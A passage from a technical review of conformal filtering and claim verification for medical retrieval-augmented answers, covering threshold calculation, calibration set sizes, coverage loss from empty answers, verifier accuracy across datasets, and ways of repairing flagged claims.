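$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,\qquad \tau=\begin{cases}V_{(k)} & \text{if } k\le n,\\ +\infty & \text{if } k=n+1,\end{cases}$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. An infinite threshold deletes everything.

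Suppose a team has labelled nine answers. Two had no bad claims, and the other seven have recorded values of 0.31, 0.45, 0.52, 0.60, 0.66, 0.78 and 0.91. For an 80% target, $k = 10 \times 0.8 = 8$, so the threshold is the eighth value, 0.78. If the tonsil answer is a new one, this threshold deletes the promise about surgery and keeps the link between enlargement and malocclusion, which scored 0.81. For a 90% target, $k = 9$ and the threshold is 0.91, which also deletes the link. For a 95% target, $10 \times 0.95 = 9.5$ rounds up to 10. There is no tenth value, so every claim is deleted and the parents get no answer.

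### Why the rank gives a guarantee

Mohri and Hashimoto prove that the threshold satisfies

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{every kept claim is good}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

To prove the guarantee, let $V_{n+1}$ be the value that the new answer would get if someone labelled it. The method assumes that the $n+1$ answers are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new answer's value is then equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ values, so the chance that it is no higher than the $k$th labelled value is $k/(n+1)$. Because $k$ was rounded up, this chance is at least $1-\alpha$. Whenever the new value is below the threshold, every bad claim in the new answer scores below the threshold and is removed.

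The upper bound follows because rounding up adds at most $1/(n+1)$. It assumes that no two recorded values are equal, so implementations usually add a tiny random number to each score to break ties, but answers without errors still tie at $-\infty$. If most drafts already have no errors, the success rate can exceed the upper bound without any filtering.

Questions drawn at random from a stable population are exchangeable. Exchangeability can fail if patients start asking about different things, or if the team replaces the answering model, the splitter or the document collection after labelling.

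The guarantee is also an average over the sets of answers the team might have labelled. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) notes this limit and adds that the success rate settles near the target as the labelled set grows. With a small set, the rate depends heavily on which answers were labelled. If a team labels 30 independent answers and no values tie, the chance that its 95% threshold has a true success rate below 95% is $0.95^{30}$, or about 21%.

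### How many labelled answers it takes

The formula gives these ranks at a 95% target:

| Labelled answers | Rank $k$ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 19 | infinite, so every claim goes |
| 19 | 19 | highest recorded value |
| 30 | 30 | highest recorded value |
| 39 | 38 | second highest |
| 100 | 96 | fifth highest |
| 1,000 | 951 | 50th highest |

With fewer than 19 labelled answers, a 95% guarantee requires deleting every claim. With 19 to 38, the highest-scoring bad claim sets the threshold, so if the verifier gave one bad claim a score of 0.99, almost every claim in later answers will be deleted. Mislabelling a good, high-scoring claim as bad can have the same effect. With 1,000 labelled answers, up to 49 can contain one of these errors above the threshold without changing it.

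A team can get the guarantee with 19 answers, but it probably needs hundreds before the threshold reflects the verifier's usual behaviour rather than its single worst result. MedScore extracted 13.6 claims per answer from forum replies, and at that rate 1,000 answers would need 13,600 labels. Few teams can pay clinicians to label that many claims, and most of the studies below used a language model instead.

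### The case for a guarantee

The strongest argument for the method is that a poor score can't break the guarantee. In HalluScan, 36% of the responses in the detector's most confident group contained hallucinations. An operator who set a threshold of 0.9 on that detector would have passed those errors to readers and might never have found out. Conformal filtering would have set a much higher threshold for the same detector, and the operator would have seen the problem as missing text, which is a better kind of failure in medicine because everybody can see it.

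The method also works with any answering model, because it needs only the text and a score. Mohri and Hashimoto applied it to GPT-4 on general tasks. The share of fully correct outputs rose from 30% to 80% on short biographies, from 78% to 93% on Natural Questions (a set of real search queries with answers in Wikipedia), and from 75% to 95% on mathematics problems. In each case the filtered outputs kept most of their claims, which shows that filtering can meet a guarantee without removing most of the content when the score separates correct claims from incorrect ones reasonably well.

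*Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) describes the usual standard for comparing such methods, which is that the best method retains the most claims among those that meet the guarantee. The guarantee is the risk cap from selective classification, with a proof that the cap holds.

The proof holds for whatever definition of "good" the labels follow. Mohri and Hashimoto allow the labels to come from domain experts, crowd workers or an automated fact checker. If a model assigns the labels and overlooks a certain kind of error, the filter will let that kind through, and the 95% guarantee will hold only as judged by that model. As with any support score, guaranteeing that claims are supported also doesn't guarantee that they are true.

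### Empty answers count as correct

An answer with no claims contains no bad claims, so it satisfies the guarantee. The proof depends on this, since deleting every claim has to be a safe last resort. But it also means that a system can meet its target mainly by returning empty answers.

Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, measured how often this happens, using general rather than medical questions and evidence from Wikipedia. They took 60 questions each from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA (questions that need several articles). For each question, a model ran up to three searches, deciding when to stop, and then wrote an answer. They tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The model that wrote each answer also split it into claims and labelled them.

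The support score was the similarity score $R(c)$ described earlier, except that it compared each passage with the search query that found it, not with the original question. Rehman and Yeh split the 60 answers at random into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing, and repeated this 100 times. With 30 calibration answers, the 95% threshold is always the highest recorded value.

At that target, GPT-6 Luna answered 17.23% of the Natural Questions, and 89.14% of those answers were fully supported. The two figures combine as

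$$P(\text{success}) = (1-0.1723) + 0.1723\times 0.8914 \approx 0.98.$$

The system therefore exceeds its 95% target, but about 83 of its 98 percentage points come from cases where it gives no answer. When it does answer, the answer has an 89% chance of being fully supported, which is lower than a reader might expect from the target.

The full results for GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions show what is lost with each increase in the target. The last two columns are approximate because they come from multiplying the published averages.

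| Target | Questions answered | Claims kept | Fully supported, among answers given | Fully supported answers per 100 questions | Flawed answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 100% | 65.3% | 65 | 35 |
| 80% | 79.3% | 63.0% | 78.1% | 62 | 17 |
| 85% | 63.0% | 46.6% | 82.2% | 52 | 11 |
| 90% | 51.4% | 36.0% | 84.5% | 43 | 8 |
| 92.5% | 35.8% | 23.7% | 86.2% | 31 | 5 |
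| 95% | 17.2% | 10.7% | 89.1% | 15 | 2 |

An 80% target halves the number of flawed answers and loses only about three fully supported ones per 100 questions, although many of the remaining answers are shorter. The last increase, from 92.5% to 95%, prevents about three flawed answers and loses about 15 fully supported ones. Under the cost rule, that is worthwhile only if a flawed answer does at least about five times as much harm as losing a good one. Part of this loss comes from the small calibration set, since the last increase moves the threshold from the second-highest recorded value to the highest.

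The loss of coverage varied a lot between datasets. On TriviaQA at the 95% target, GPT-6 Luna answered 51.2% of questions, and 95.6% of the answers were fully supported. Without a filter, 85.3% of its TriviaQA answers were fully supported, so an 80% target deleted less than 2% of the claims. The smaller Llama model answered slightly more questions than GPT-6 Luna on all three datasets at the 95% target, but this is weak evidence of which model is better because each model labelled its own claims.

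All these percentages are rough. 17% of a test half is about five answers, and the 100 splits reuse the same 60 answers, so repeating the split adds no new evidence. The trend is more reliable than the exact percentages, because stricter targets meant fewer answers for both models on all three datasets.

Rehman and Yeh's earlier study, *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used the same three datasets and 30/30 design. However, it ran up to three searches in a fixed loop, rewriting the query for each one after the first, and the model did not control when the search stopped. At the 95% target, between 95.8% and 97.2% of filtered answers counted as fully supported in every combination of model and dataset. The share of questions that still had an answer ranged from 9.7% to 51.4%.

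The worst case was GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions. Its overall success rate was 96.43%, but it answered only 9.70% of questions. Raising the target from 80% had removed six in seven of the remaining answers, yet the share that were fully supported rose only from 70.28% to 71.72%. The similarity score evidently didn't separate good claims from bad ones near the top of its range. The guarantee still held because unanswered questions count as successes. About three answers per test half is very little data, but the same model's results on HotpotQA got worse at the strictest target, falling from 85.1% to 78.5%.

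This objection is serious when a conformal target is quoted on its own, but weaker against the method itself. If a system's developers publish both how often it answers and how often those answers succeed, the tradeoff is visible, and an operator could reasonably prefer a tool that answers half the questions well. Whether withholding an answer is safe depends on what the reader does next. A clinician can look the answer up, but a patient at home may have nobody to ask. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) makes a stronger criticism, that filtering answers after they are generated often leaves them incomplete or unhelpful, and proposes calibrating how the model samples them instead.

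### Whether the surviving claims answer the question

An answer can also fail even if it keeps some claims. At a threshold of 0.9, the tonsil answer is non-empty and fully supported, but it no longer includes the link the parents asked about. It would still count as a success under Rehman and Yeh's measures.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, propose four measures that catch more of these failures:

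- *Non-empty rate* is the share of answers with at least one claim left.
- *Non-vacuous empirical factuality* is the share of those non-empty answers in which every claim is right.
- *Sufficient correctness* is the share of answers that still contain enough correct information to work out the answer to the question.
- *Conditional sufficient correctness* is the same share among answers that were sufficient before filtering, so it measures only the damage the filter did.

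The last measure is the most useful for choosing a threshold because it doesn't count a poor draft against the filter. It is close to claim retention but gives more weight to claims the answer depends on.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on biographies, mathematics problems and Natural Questions, again without a medical dataset. They gave the answering model a reference text sufficient for the answer, as if the search had worked perfectly. Even so, every scoring method they compared on the biographies kept only a limited share of the true claims at high targets. A medical system with an imperfect search would presumably do worse, because some true claims would have no passage to support them.

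### When new answers differ from the labelled ones

The same study tested what happens when exchangeability fails. In one experiment, the team set thresholds for answers from open models using either 50 labelled examples from those models or 50 human-labelled GPT-4 examples from Mohri and Hashimoto's study. With the GPT-4 examples, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, especially at high targets, and the shortfall was largest in mathematics. Some entailment-based scorers still met the target with one answering model, but they deleted many more true claims to do so, and this didn't hold for other models.

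A team can easily create this kind of mismatch by accident if it labels a few hundred answers to set its threshold and later upgrades its answering model. The old threshold is probably too strict if the new model makes fewer errors. But if the new model's errors are subtler and score higher, the guarantee can fail without any sign in the text.

In another experiment, GPT-5-nano rewrote a share of the true claims as plausible false ones, and the team kept only the rewrites that the model accepted as something it might have written. Factuality fell further below the target as the share rose from 10% to 25% to 50%. This is a harsh test, since it raises the error rate and makes the new errors deliberately convincing. Factuality returned to the target when the team added enough similar false claims to the calibration set, but the threshold rose and many more answers came out empty. The guarantee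 can therefore allow for convincing errors only if the team expects them, and doing so greatly reduces coverage.

A milder failure can occur even when the assumption holds, because the guarantee is an average over all questions. A system can meet 90% overall while doing worse on one group. Cherian and colleagues found this with model-written biographies, where the standard method's error rate varied with how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page and was higher for obscure subjects. In medicine, questions about rare diseases are the most likely to have this problem.

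One remedy is to calibrate a separate threshold for each group on that group's labelled answers. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) proves a guarantee for each group and notes that small groups get stricter thresholds and keep fewer claims. As the table of ranks shows, at a 95% target the system gives no answers about a disease with fewer than 19 labelled answers, and the single worst claim sets the threshold for a disease with 30. Cherian and colleagues instead share data between groups by fitting one function that sets the threshold from several features of the question and answer. Their filter kept more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones.

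### Better scores and cheaper ones

The guarantee holds for any score, so the only benefit of a better score is that more content is retained. Chen and colleagues compared scores from language models prompted to rate each claim with scores from small NLI models that compare the claim with the reference text. On biographies, an NLI model that processes the whole reference at once matched or beat the language models at every setting they compared.

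Bigger scorers didn't reliably help. Within the Qwen3 family, a model with 0.6 billion parameters preserved sufficient answers as well as one with 32 billion at the 95% target. Giving the scorer the reference text helped, as did averaging several ratings and asking for a number instead of yes or no. Asking the model to reason step by step made no consistent difference.

The paper reports a compute saving of more than 100 times. But by its estimates for a single call, the small model, DeBERTa, needs about 29 times fewer operations than gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and about 67 times fewer than Qwen3-8B. The ratio for gpt-oss-20b would pass 100 if that model rated each claim five times, as it does when the team averages ratings. Even the smaller saving matters, because the system scores every claim in every answer. The comparison doesn't include the strongest commercial models as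 scorers, and it uses biographies with a matching Wikipedia page, which make entailment easy to judge. A larger model might do better on medical claims that require converting a dose or combining two trials.

### Results on medical questions

Two experiments applied these methods to medical question answering, and both used MedLFQA, a collection of consumer health and medication questions with reference answers. To build the labelled version, Cherian and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo answer each question, GPT-4o split the answers into claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo label each claim according to whether the reference answer supported it. A language model had also written many of the reference answers. The answering model had no retrieved literature, and the scores measured its own confidence, for example by how often a claim recurred when it answered again. The experiments therefore test conformal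 thresholds on medical text, but not with a verifier that reads evidence.

At a 90% target, a standard confidence score kept an average of 24% of the claims. Cherian and colleagues trained a weighted combination of four scores to keep as many claims as possible under the same guarantee. This raised retention to 39%, but the filter still deleted about three claims in five. Their calibration sets had 2,354 answers, so the loss came from weak scores rather than the small-sample problem. The drafts also came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old model, and drafts with fewer errors would allow a lower threshold.

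One of their examples is the question "How often is a shingles vaccine required?" The draft answer said that the vaccine is for adults aged 50 and over, that it is given in two doses, two to six months apart, and that people need it once in a lifetime. It ended with advice to consult a healthcare provider. The standard method at 90% removed nearly all of this.

Their alternative is to fix the amount of content and let the guarantee vary. The system aims to keep at least 70% of the claims in each answer and reports the probability that what remains has no errors. For the vaccine question, that probability was 63%, and almost all of the answer was kept. Across the dataset, the stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85%, and in each band the share of answers without errors matched the stated probability. Reporting a lower probability is more honest than guaranteeing 90% by deleting the answer,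 but it doesn't tell the reader which claim to doubt.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same labelled answers but defines failure differently. So far, a single false claim has made the whole answer a failure. Here the loss is the answer's residual error rate, which is the share of its kept claims that are false, or zero if no claims are kept. Keeping the average loss to 10% is much easier than achieving a 90% chance that an answer contains no false claims. If each claim in a ten-claim answer had an independent 10% chance of being false, the average loss would meet the 10% limit, but only about 35% of answers would be fully correct.

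This loss can rise when the threshold does. In the tonsil answer, one of the six claims kept at 0.5 is bad. Raising the threshold to 0.6 removes a good claim, so the share of bad claims rises to one in five. At 0.75 the bad claim is removed too, and the share falls to zero. The standard method for controlling an average loss assumes that a stricter threshold never increases the loss, so Prinster and colleagues instead start at the strictest threshold and loosen it step by step. At each step they average the losses on the labelled answers and one imaginary answer with the worst possible loss, and they stop before the average exceeds the limit.

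They calibrated on a random 70% of the answers, tested on the rest, and repeated this 25 times for limits from 0.5% to 10%. The share of false claims stayed at or below the limit throughout. The method kept at least as many true claims as two existing alternatives, and often many more. The paper plots retention as curves without stating values, so it ranks the methods but gives no figure to compare with Cherian and colleagues' 39%.

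The theorem behind the method is weaker than the one for flawless answers. It bounds the average loss by $\alpha + K\epsilon$, where $K$ limits how fast the loss can change with the threshold and $\epsilon$ measures how much the chosen threshold depends on any one labelled answer. When the loss is the share of false claims, no finite $K$ strictly applies, because that share jumps each time the threshold passes a score. The measurements on held-out answers are therefore better evidence than the proof for this loss.

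A third medical study, *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026), limits the share of false items in a different task, where a model extracts facts from drug labels and radiology reports. It has familiar weaknesses: GPT-5-mini checked the drug-label facts, the radiology test covered only 100 reports, and the guarantee could fail if some drug types or report formats are harder than others.

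Prinster and colleagues write that an average guarantee is useful for deciding whether to deploy a system across a population, but less informative about a particular case. A hospital could use one to compare two verifiers or to decide whether a tool is ready for its patients. The parents in the tonsil example would learn only how often answers like theirs are free of errors, and their answer would count as error-free even if the filter had deleted every claim in it.

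## Tests of verifiers and thresholds on labelled claims

At any threshold, the number of good claims a team loses depends on the verifier's quality. Researchers measure that quality by running the verifier on labelled claims and counting its mistakes. Biomedical verifiers do well on text that resembles their training data but often do much worse on other text. Some of the difficulty comes from the labels, which another language model often writes.

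### Where verifiers get their training labels

Košprdić and colleagues trained VerifAI's verification engine on SciFact, a dataset in which experts wrote scientific claims and labelled each one against the abstract of a cited paper. They merged the sentence-level labels so that each pair of claim and abstract had one label, which left 1,213 pairs. They then fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small language model suited to classification, on most of these pairs.

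Experts can't label millions of claims, so Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Med-V1*, used language models instead. The team, mostly at the US National Library of Medicine, sampled a million PubMed articles. For each article, GPT-4o-mini wrote one claim that the article might support and one that it might refute. A search then fetched the ten most relevant articles for each claim, and GPT-4o-mini scored each claim-article pair from −2 (strong contradiction) to +2 (strong agreement). Where a claim's articles received conflicting verdicts, two stronger models also scored the pairs. A pair entered the training set only if at least two of the three models gave the same score and the third was within one point. The team used the resulting 1.5 million pairs to train two models of three billion parameters each, small enough to check citations in bulk.

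Three people with biomedical training labelled 100 of these pairs and then agreed on a label for each. The models' label matched the agreed label exactly in 74 cases, while the people's own first labels matched it in 54, 57 and 69. The models' labels therefore look at least as reliable as one trained person's. But the sample contained only pairs on which the models had nearly agreed, and those are probably easier than average.

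Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *MedRAGChecker*, relied on a single teacher. GPT-4.1 split answers into claims and labelled each as entailed, neutral or contradicted by the retrieved passages, and four medical language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters learned to copy it. Copying a large model in this way is called distillation. The four students were good at different labels, so the team combined them in an ensemble that weights each student separately for each label. If student $m$ gives label $y$ a probability $p_m(y)$, the ensemble's score is

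$$s(y)=\sum_m \frac{F1_m^{(y)}}{\sum_{k}F1_{k}^{(y)}}\;p_m(y),$$

where $F1_m^{(y)}$ is that student's F1 score for the label on development data. A student that is good at spotting contradictions therefore has more influence over whether a claim counts as contradicted.

### Adding a knowledge graph

MedRAGChecker also compares claims with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between two items, such as aspirin and Reye's syndrome. A program matches the claim's subject, relation and object to the graph and calculates a score $s_{KG}$ between 0 and 1 for how well the graph supports it. The final support score combines this with the ensemble's probability of entailment, $p$:

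$$P^{*}=\sigma\big(\beta\,\mathrm{logit}(p)+(1-\beta)\,\mathrm{logit}(s_{KG})\big).$$

Here logit, the inverse of $\sigma$, turns a probability into log-odds. A claim that the graph doesn't cover keeps its text score. Ji and colleagues recommend a threshold of 0.5 and $\beta = 0.7$, which gives the text more weight than the graph.

The graph is meant to catch claims that resemble the evidence but are dangerous. In the paper's example, the claim recommends aspirin for fever in children with viral infections. The retrieved passage says that aspirin reduces fever but also warns against it because of Reye's syndrome, a rare and serious illness. The text checker still scored the claim 0.93, and the graph lowered the score to 0.20. At the recommended weight, however, a graph score of 0.01 would lower 0.93 only to about 0.61, and the claim would stay in the answer. At this setting, the graph can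 therefore decide whether a claim with a borderline text score stays in the answer, but it will rarely remove one with a high text score.

Two annotators judged 86 claims on which the graph had changed the decision. Their labels agreed with the text-only verdict 63.4% of the time and with the combined verdict 69.8% of the time, a difference of five or six claims. In a separate breakdown, the graph helped most with claims about drugs and did harm in 23% of the changed decisions on general lifestyle and guideline claims. Ji and colleagues added a gate that limits the graph's influence on claims that aren't about drugs.

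### Scores on familiar and unfamiliar text

The main results come from different tests, so the rows of this table don't rank the verifiers.

| Verifier | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VerifAI's DeBERTa | 122 held-out SciFact pairs | F1 0.88 |
| VerifAI's DeBERTa | HealthVer, claims about COVID-19 | F1 0.44 to 0.48 |
| Med-V1 | 14,274 pairs from five datasets | accuracy 0.728 and 0.732 |
| MedRAGChecker's ensemble | held-out claims labelled by GPT-4.1 | accuracy 87.4%, F1 0.53 for entailed claims |

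The F1 score of VerifAI's engine was about half as high on health claims found through web searches as on expert-written scientific claims. The better of its two versions recognised only 29% of the supported claims in HealthVer, and only 67% of the claims it marked as supported had that label. A system that kept only the claims marked as supported would have a low retention of 29% and a high residual error rate of 33%. Košprdić and colleagues also compared their fine-tuned model with three versions of GPT-4 on the 122 SciFact pairs. Their model reached an accuracy of 0.89 and the GPT-4 versions reached 0.80 to 0.81, but their model had the advantage of training on similar examples.

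The engine was weakest on contradictions. One claim was that the most common adverse events with semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and obesity, are cardiovascular. According to the abstract, they were gastrointestinal, but the engine labelled the claim "no evidence" because the text contained no explicit denial. The team also tested the whole system on 178 biomedical questions, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce the reference labels. Overall accuracy was 81% to 84%, but only 8% to 19% of the claims that the engine marked as contradicted had that reference label. Contradictions made up 22% of the SciFact test and are presumably much rarer in answers written from the abstracts they cite, so the base-rate problem probably also explains this low share.

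Med-V1 was more consistent across datasets. None of its training labels came from the five test datasets, and its average accuracy was within the 0.717 to 0.736 range of much larger models, including GPT-5. The untrained versions of the same small models scored 0.511 and 0.515. On MedAESQA, which contains sentences from model-written medical answers and the papers they cite, the two Med-V1 models scored 0.748 and 0.733, and GPT-5 scored 0.703. Of the five datasets, MedAESQA is the closest to checking a cited medical answer, so this result suggests that a small verifier can be good enough for that task.

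The test labels account for some of the errors behind Med-V1's accuracy of 0.73. Two annotators reviewed 200 cases in which Med-V1 disagreed with the official label. They judged that in 68% of the cases for one model and 71% for the other, either Med-V1's answer was also acceptable or the claim was too badly worded to judge. If those proportions held for all the disagreements, the true error rate would be about 8% or 9%, not 27%. That estimate is optimistic, because the annotators could see the model's reasoning and didn't check the cases where Med-V1 agreed with a wrong label. Still, such noisy labels make it hard to tell from this benchmark whether newer models are better verifiers.

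MedRAGChecker's 87.4% accuracy depends heavily on neutral claims, for which the ensemble's F1 was 0.95, compared with 0.53 for entailed claims and 0.41 for contradicted ones. A threshold on the support score has to separate entailed claims from the rest, so the F1 for entailed claims is the more relevant figure. One of the four student models had a higher F1 than the ensemble on contradicted claims (0.53), so the weighting by label didn't fully work as designed.

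### When two labelling models disagree

These scores measure how well the students imitate GPT-4.1, which could itself be wrong. Ji and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o label the same pairs of claims and evidence.

| Dataset | Questions | Same label | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | research questions based on paper titles | 96.2% | 0.84 |
| MedQuAD | consumer questions from US health websites | 91.9% | 0.74 |
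| LiveQA | consumers' questions to the National Library of Medicine | 68.9% | 0.53 |
| MedRedQA | patients' questions on the forum r/AskDocs | 32.1% | 0.13 |

Cohen's kappa adjusts for chance agreement, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The figures imply that the two models would have agreed on about 76% of PubMedQA claims by chance, because most claims there get the same label. On MedRedQA, they would have agreed on about 22% by chance, and they actually agreed on only 32%. At most one of two conflicting labels can be right, so the two models' average accuracy on MedRedQA can't be above 66%.

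A team can report very different levels of support for the same answers depending on which verifier it chooses. With GPT-4.1 as the teacher, 31.4% of the claims in one model's MedRedQA answers were labelled as entailed and 48.0% as contradicted. With GPT-4o as the teacher, the figures were 12.7% and 5.6%. MedRAGChecker's finished pipeline, which uses the distilled students and the graph, labelled 84.2% as entailed. The pipeline also splits the answers into claims with its own student model, so the claims aren't identical, but the difference between 12.7% and 84.2% is far too large for splitting alone to explain.

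The likely cause is a lack of relevant evidence. By GPT-4.1's labels, the passages retrieved for MedRedQA supported only 14% to 16% of the claims in the reference answers, which verified clinicians had written. On PubMedQA the share was at least 97%. When passages barely address a claim, the label depends on how each model handles missing evidence, and GPT-4.1 seems much more likely than GPT-4o to label the claim as contradicted. A filter that required support from the MedRedQA passages would delete about five out of six claims from the clinicians' own answers.

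GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 come from the same company and may share mistakes, so a kappa of 0.84 between these two teachers shows that their labels are stable but not necessarily right. Low agreement is more informative, because it means a threshold calibrated on one teacher's labels has no clear meaning under another's. The same uncertainty affects any system that uses a verifier's verdicts as a reward when training the answering model. Human labels aren't a perfect standard either. When two people rated the correctness of 100 answers for Ji and colleagues, their kappa was 0.32.

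### Strict and lenient readings of clinical guidelines

Med-V1's five-point scale has two natural thresholds for keeping a claim, partial support and strong support. Jin and colleagues ran Med-V1 on about 57,000 statements from clinical practice guidelines, each with a single cited article. Med-V1 rated 24.4% of the statements as strongly supported and another 29.8% as partially supported. Accepting partial support would therefore keep 54.2% of the statements, compared with 24.4% if strong support were required.

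Guidelines are far from perfect, but it's unlikely that three quarters of their cited statements should be deleted. Med-V1 reads only titles and abstracts, so it cannot confirm details that appear only in the full text. A guideline may also cite a paper as background rather than as proof of the statement.

Med-V1 marked about 5% of the statements as partly or strongly contradicted by their sources. Two annotators reviewed 100 of these, half from each group, and confirmed 32 as real misattributions. One guideline said that exercise before a knee replacement improved physical function 12 weeks after surgery, and cited a small trial that had found no lasting benefit. The flags are useful to an editor even if two in three are wrong, because an editor can dismiss false alarms. A program that deleted every flagged statement would do more damage, because it would also delete statements that were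 correctly cited.

### Raising the threshold on 6,921 claims

The guideline audit reviewed only flagged statements, so it can't show how many errors Med-V1 missed. To measure error recall and retention together, a study needs labels for every claim and plenty of bad claims. One test set in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) had only four unsupported claims out of 45. In one run, a single mistake on those four lowered a verifier's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on good and on bad claims) to 79.0, from 92.7 in a run without that mistake.

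In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) used a corpus introduced in *RAGTruth* (2024), in which people marked the unsupported words in answers that language models had written from given sources. The answers cover question answering, news summaries and descriptions of businesses, with no particular focus on medicine. A fine-tuned detector flagged 916 of 2,700 answers as likely to contain a hallucination, and it was right about 740 of them. A program split the 916 answers into 7,926 claims and matched 6,921 of these to their position in the text. A claim counted as bad if it overlapped any marked words, which gave 1,206 bad claims.

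The verifier was Qwen-2.5-32B, an open language model that answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether the source supported the claim. The support score was the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The table shows retention and residual error rate, calculated from the published counts. The last column gives the number of extra good claims flagged for each extra error caught, compared with the row above.

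| Threshold | Error recall | Flag precision | Good claims kept | Residual error rate | Good claims lost per extra error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | – | 100% | 17.4% | – |
| 0.10 | 78.9% | 46.4% | 80.8% | 5.2% | 1.2 |
| 0.30 | 83.9% | 42.3% | 75.9% | 4.3% | 4.7 |
| 0.50 | 85.8% | 40.1% | 72.9% | 3.9% | 7.4 |
| 0.70 | 87.8% | 37.0% | 68.5% | 3.6% | 10.5 |
| 0.90 | 91.0% | 33.1% | 61.2% | 3.0% | 10.7 |

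Most of the benefit comes from the lowest threshold, 0.10, which removes nearly four in five errors and about one good claim for each. Raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.50 removes 83 more errors and 451 more good claims. Raising it from 0.50 to 0.90 removes another 63 errors and 668 good claims, or about eleven good claims per error. The remaining 108 errors score 0.90 or higher, but so do 3,498 good claims, and a stricter threshold would remove some of those too.

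If keeping a bad claim is nine times as bad as losing a good one, the cost rule gives a threshold of 0.9, but on these counts 0.50 does the least harm of the thresholds tested. Raising the threshold to 0.90 is worthwhile only if keeping a bad claim is at least about eleven times as bad as losing a good one. If the two errors are equally bad, even the 0.10 threshold does more harm than good, because it flags 1,098 good claims and only 952 bad ones.

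The rule fails here because the score isn't a calibrated probability, as Mulakkayala and colleagues point out. If it were, at least 90% of the claims scoring below 0.10 would be bad, but only 46% were. Among claims scoring between 0.50 and 0.90, 91% were good. The verifier's scores are much too low by the standard of these labels, so a threshold that sounds moderate is strict in practice.

The same threshold can also be much stricter on one kind of text than another. In summaries, the median support score was 0.971, and a threshold of 0.50 flagged 34.3% of the claims. In question answering, the task closest to what the medical systems do, the median was 0.562 and the same threshold flagged 49.6%. A medical team shouldn't copy a threshold from another task, but it may not need many labels to check one. *RAGScope* (2026) reports that good calibration on familiar data can invert on a new source,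 and that 50 to 200 labels from that source were enough to recover a useful ranking.

### How a good ranking produces mostly false flags

The verifier's area under the ROC curve was 0.881, which means that a randomly chosen bad claim would have a lower support score than a randomly chosen good claim about 88% of the time. Although the verifier ranked claims well, only 40% of the claims it flagged at a threshold of 0.50 were bad.

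Both figures are right, because flag precision depends on the ratio of good to bad claims and the area under the curve does not. The test had 474 good claims for every 100 bad ones. At a threshold of 0.50, the verifier flags 86 of those 100 bad claims and 128 (27%) of the 474 good ones, so 86 of 214 flags are correct, a flag precision of 40%. With equal numbers of good and bad claims, the same verifier at the same threshold would have a flag precision of 76% and the same area under the curve.

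In most medical drafts, a smaller share of flags would be correct than in this test. The detector had already selected suspicious answers, so 17.4% of the claims were bad. If error recall and the false-flag rate stayed the same in drafts with 5% bad claims, only about one flag in seven would be correct.

Changing the threshold within the tested range doesn't solve the problem, because only 18% of the claims scored between 0.10 and 0.90. Flag precision never rose above 46%. Thresholds below 0.10 might do better, but the study didn't test them.

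Some of the false flags may be errors that the human annotators missed. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that RAGTruth's original labels overlook a substantial number of hallucinations. If a third of the 1,549 false flags at the 0.50 threshold were real errors, flag precision would be about 60%. The labels can also be too strict as a test of truth, because *RAGTruth* counts information missing from the source as a hallucination even when it may be true. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain. The rise in the number of false flags per extra error caught is more reliable, unless the errors that annotators missed are concentrated among claims with high scores.

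### Deleting, substituting or rewriting

The same study tested what a system should do with a claim once the verifier has flagged it. At a threshold of 0.50, the verifier flagged 3,014 of the 7,926 claims, and Mulakkayala and colleagues produced three repaired versions of each of the 916 answers:

- *Deletion* removes every flagged claim.
- *Substitution* replaces the claim with the piece of the source that shares the most words with it, and deletes the claim if that piece fails a check.
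- *Rewriting* asks a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to correct the claim. If the new version fails the check, the system tries substitution and then deletion.

The check rejects any new text with numbers, dates or names that aren't in the source, and the verifier then scores the new text again.

One flagged claim was "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source mentioned the possible sentence but not the arrest date, and the verifier gave the whole claim a score of 0.00. Deletion removed both the supported and the unsupported part. Substitution and rewriting kept the supported part. Substitution inserted the source's own sentence, "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison," and rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison."

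This is partly a failure of splitting, since the claim contains two facts. If the splitter had separated them, deletion could have kept the prison sentence too. Similarly, if a medical claim named the right drug but added an unsupported dose, deleting the claim would remove both.

Substitution can also fail badly. In one restaurant description, a flagged claim about a classy, casual ambiance was replaced with the piece of the source that shared the most words with it, which said that the menu was "too scattered and overwhelming". The study's retention measure counts that sentence as preserved content.

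Three language models then judged whether each full answer still contained unsupported content. In this table, the substitution figure for text and some of the judges' percentages are recalculated from other results in the paper.

| | Untouched | Deletion | Substitution | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims retained | 100% | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |
| Text retained | 100% | 64.3% | about 75% | 80.1% |
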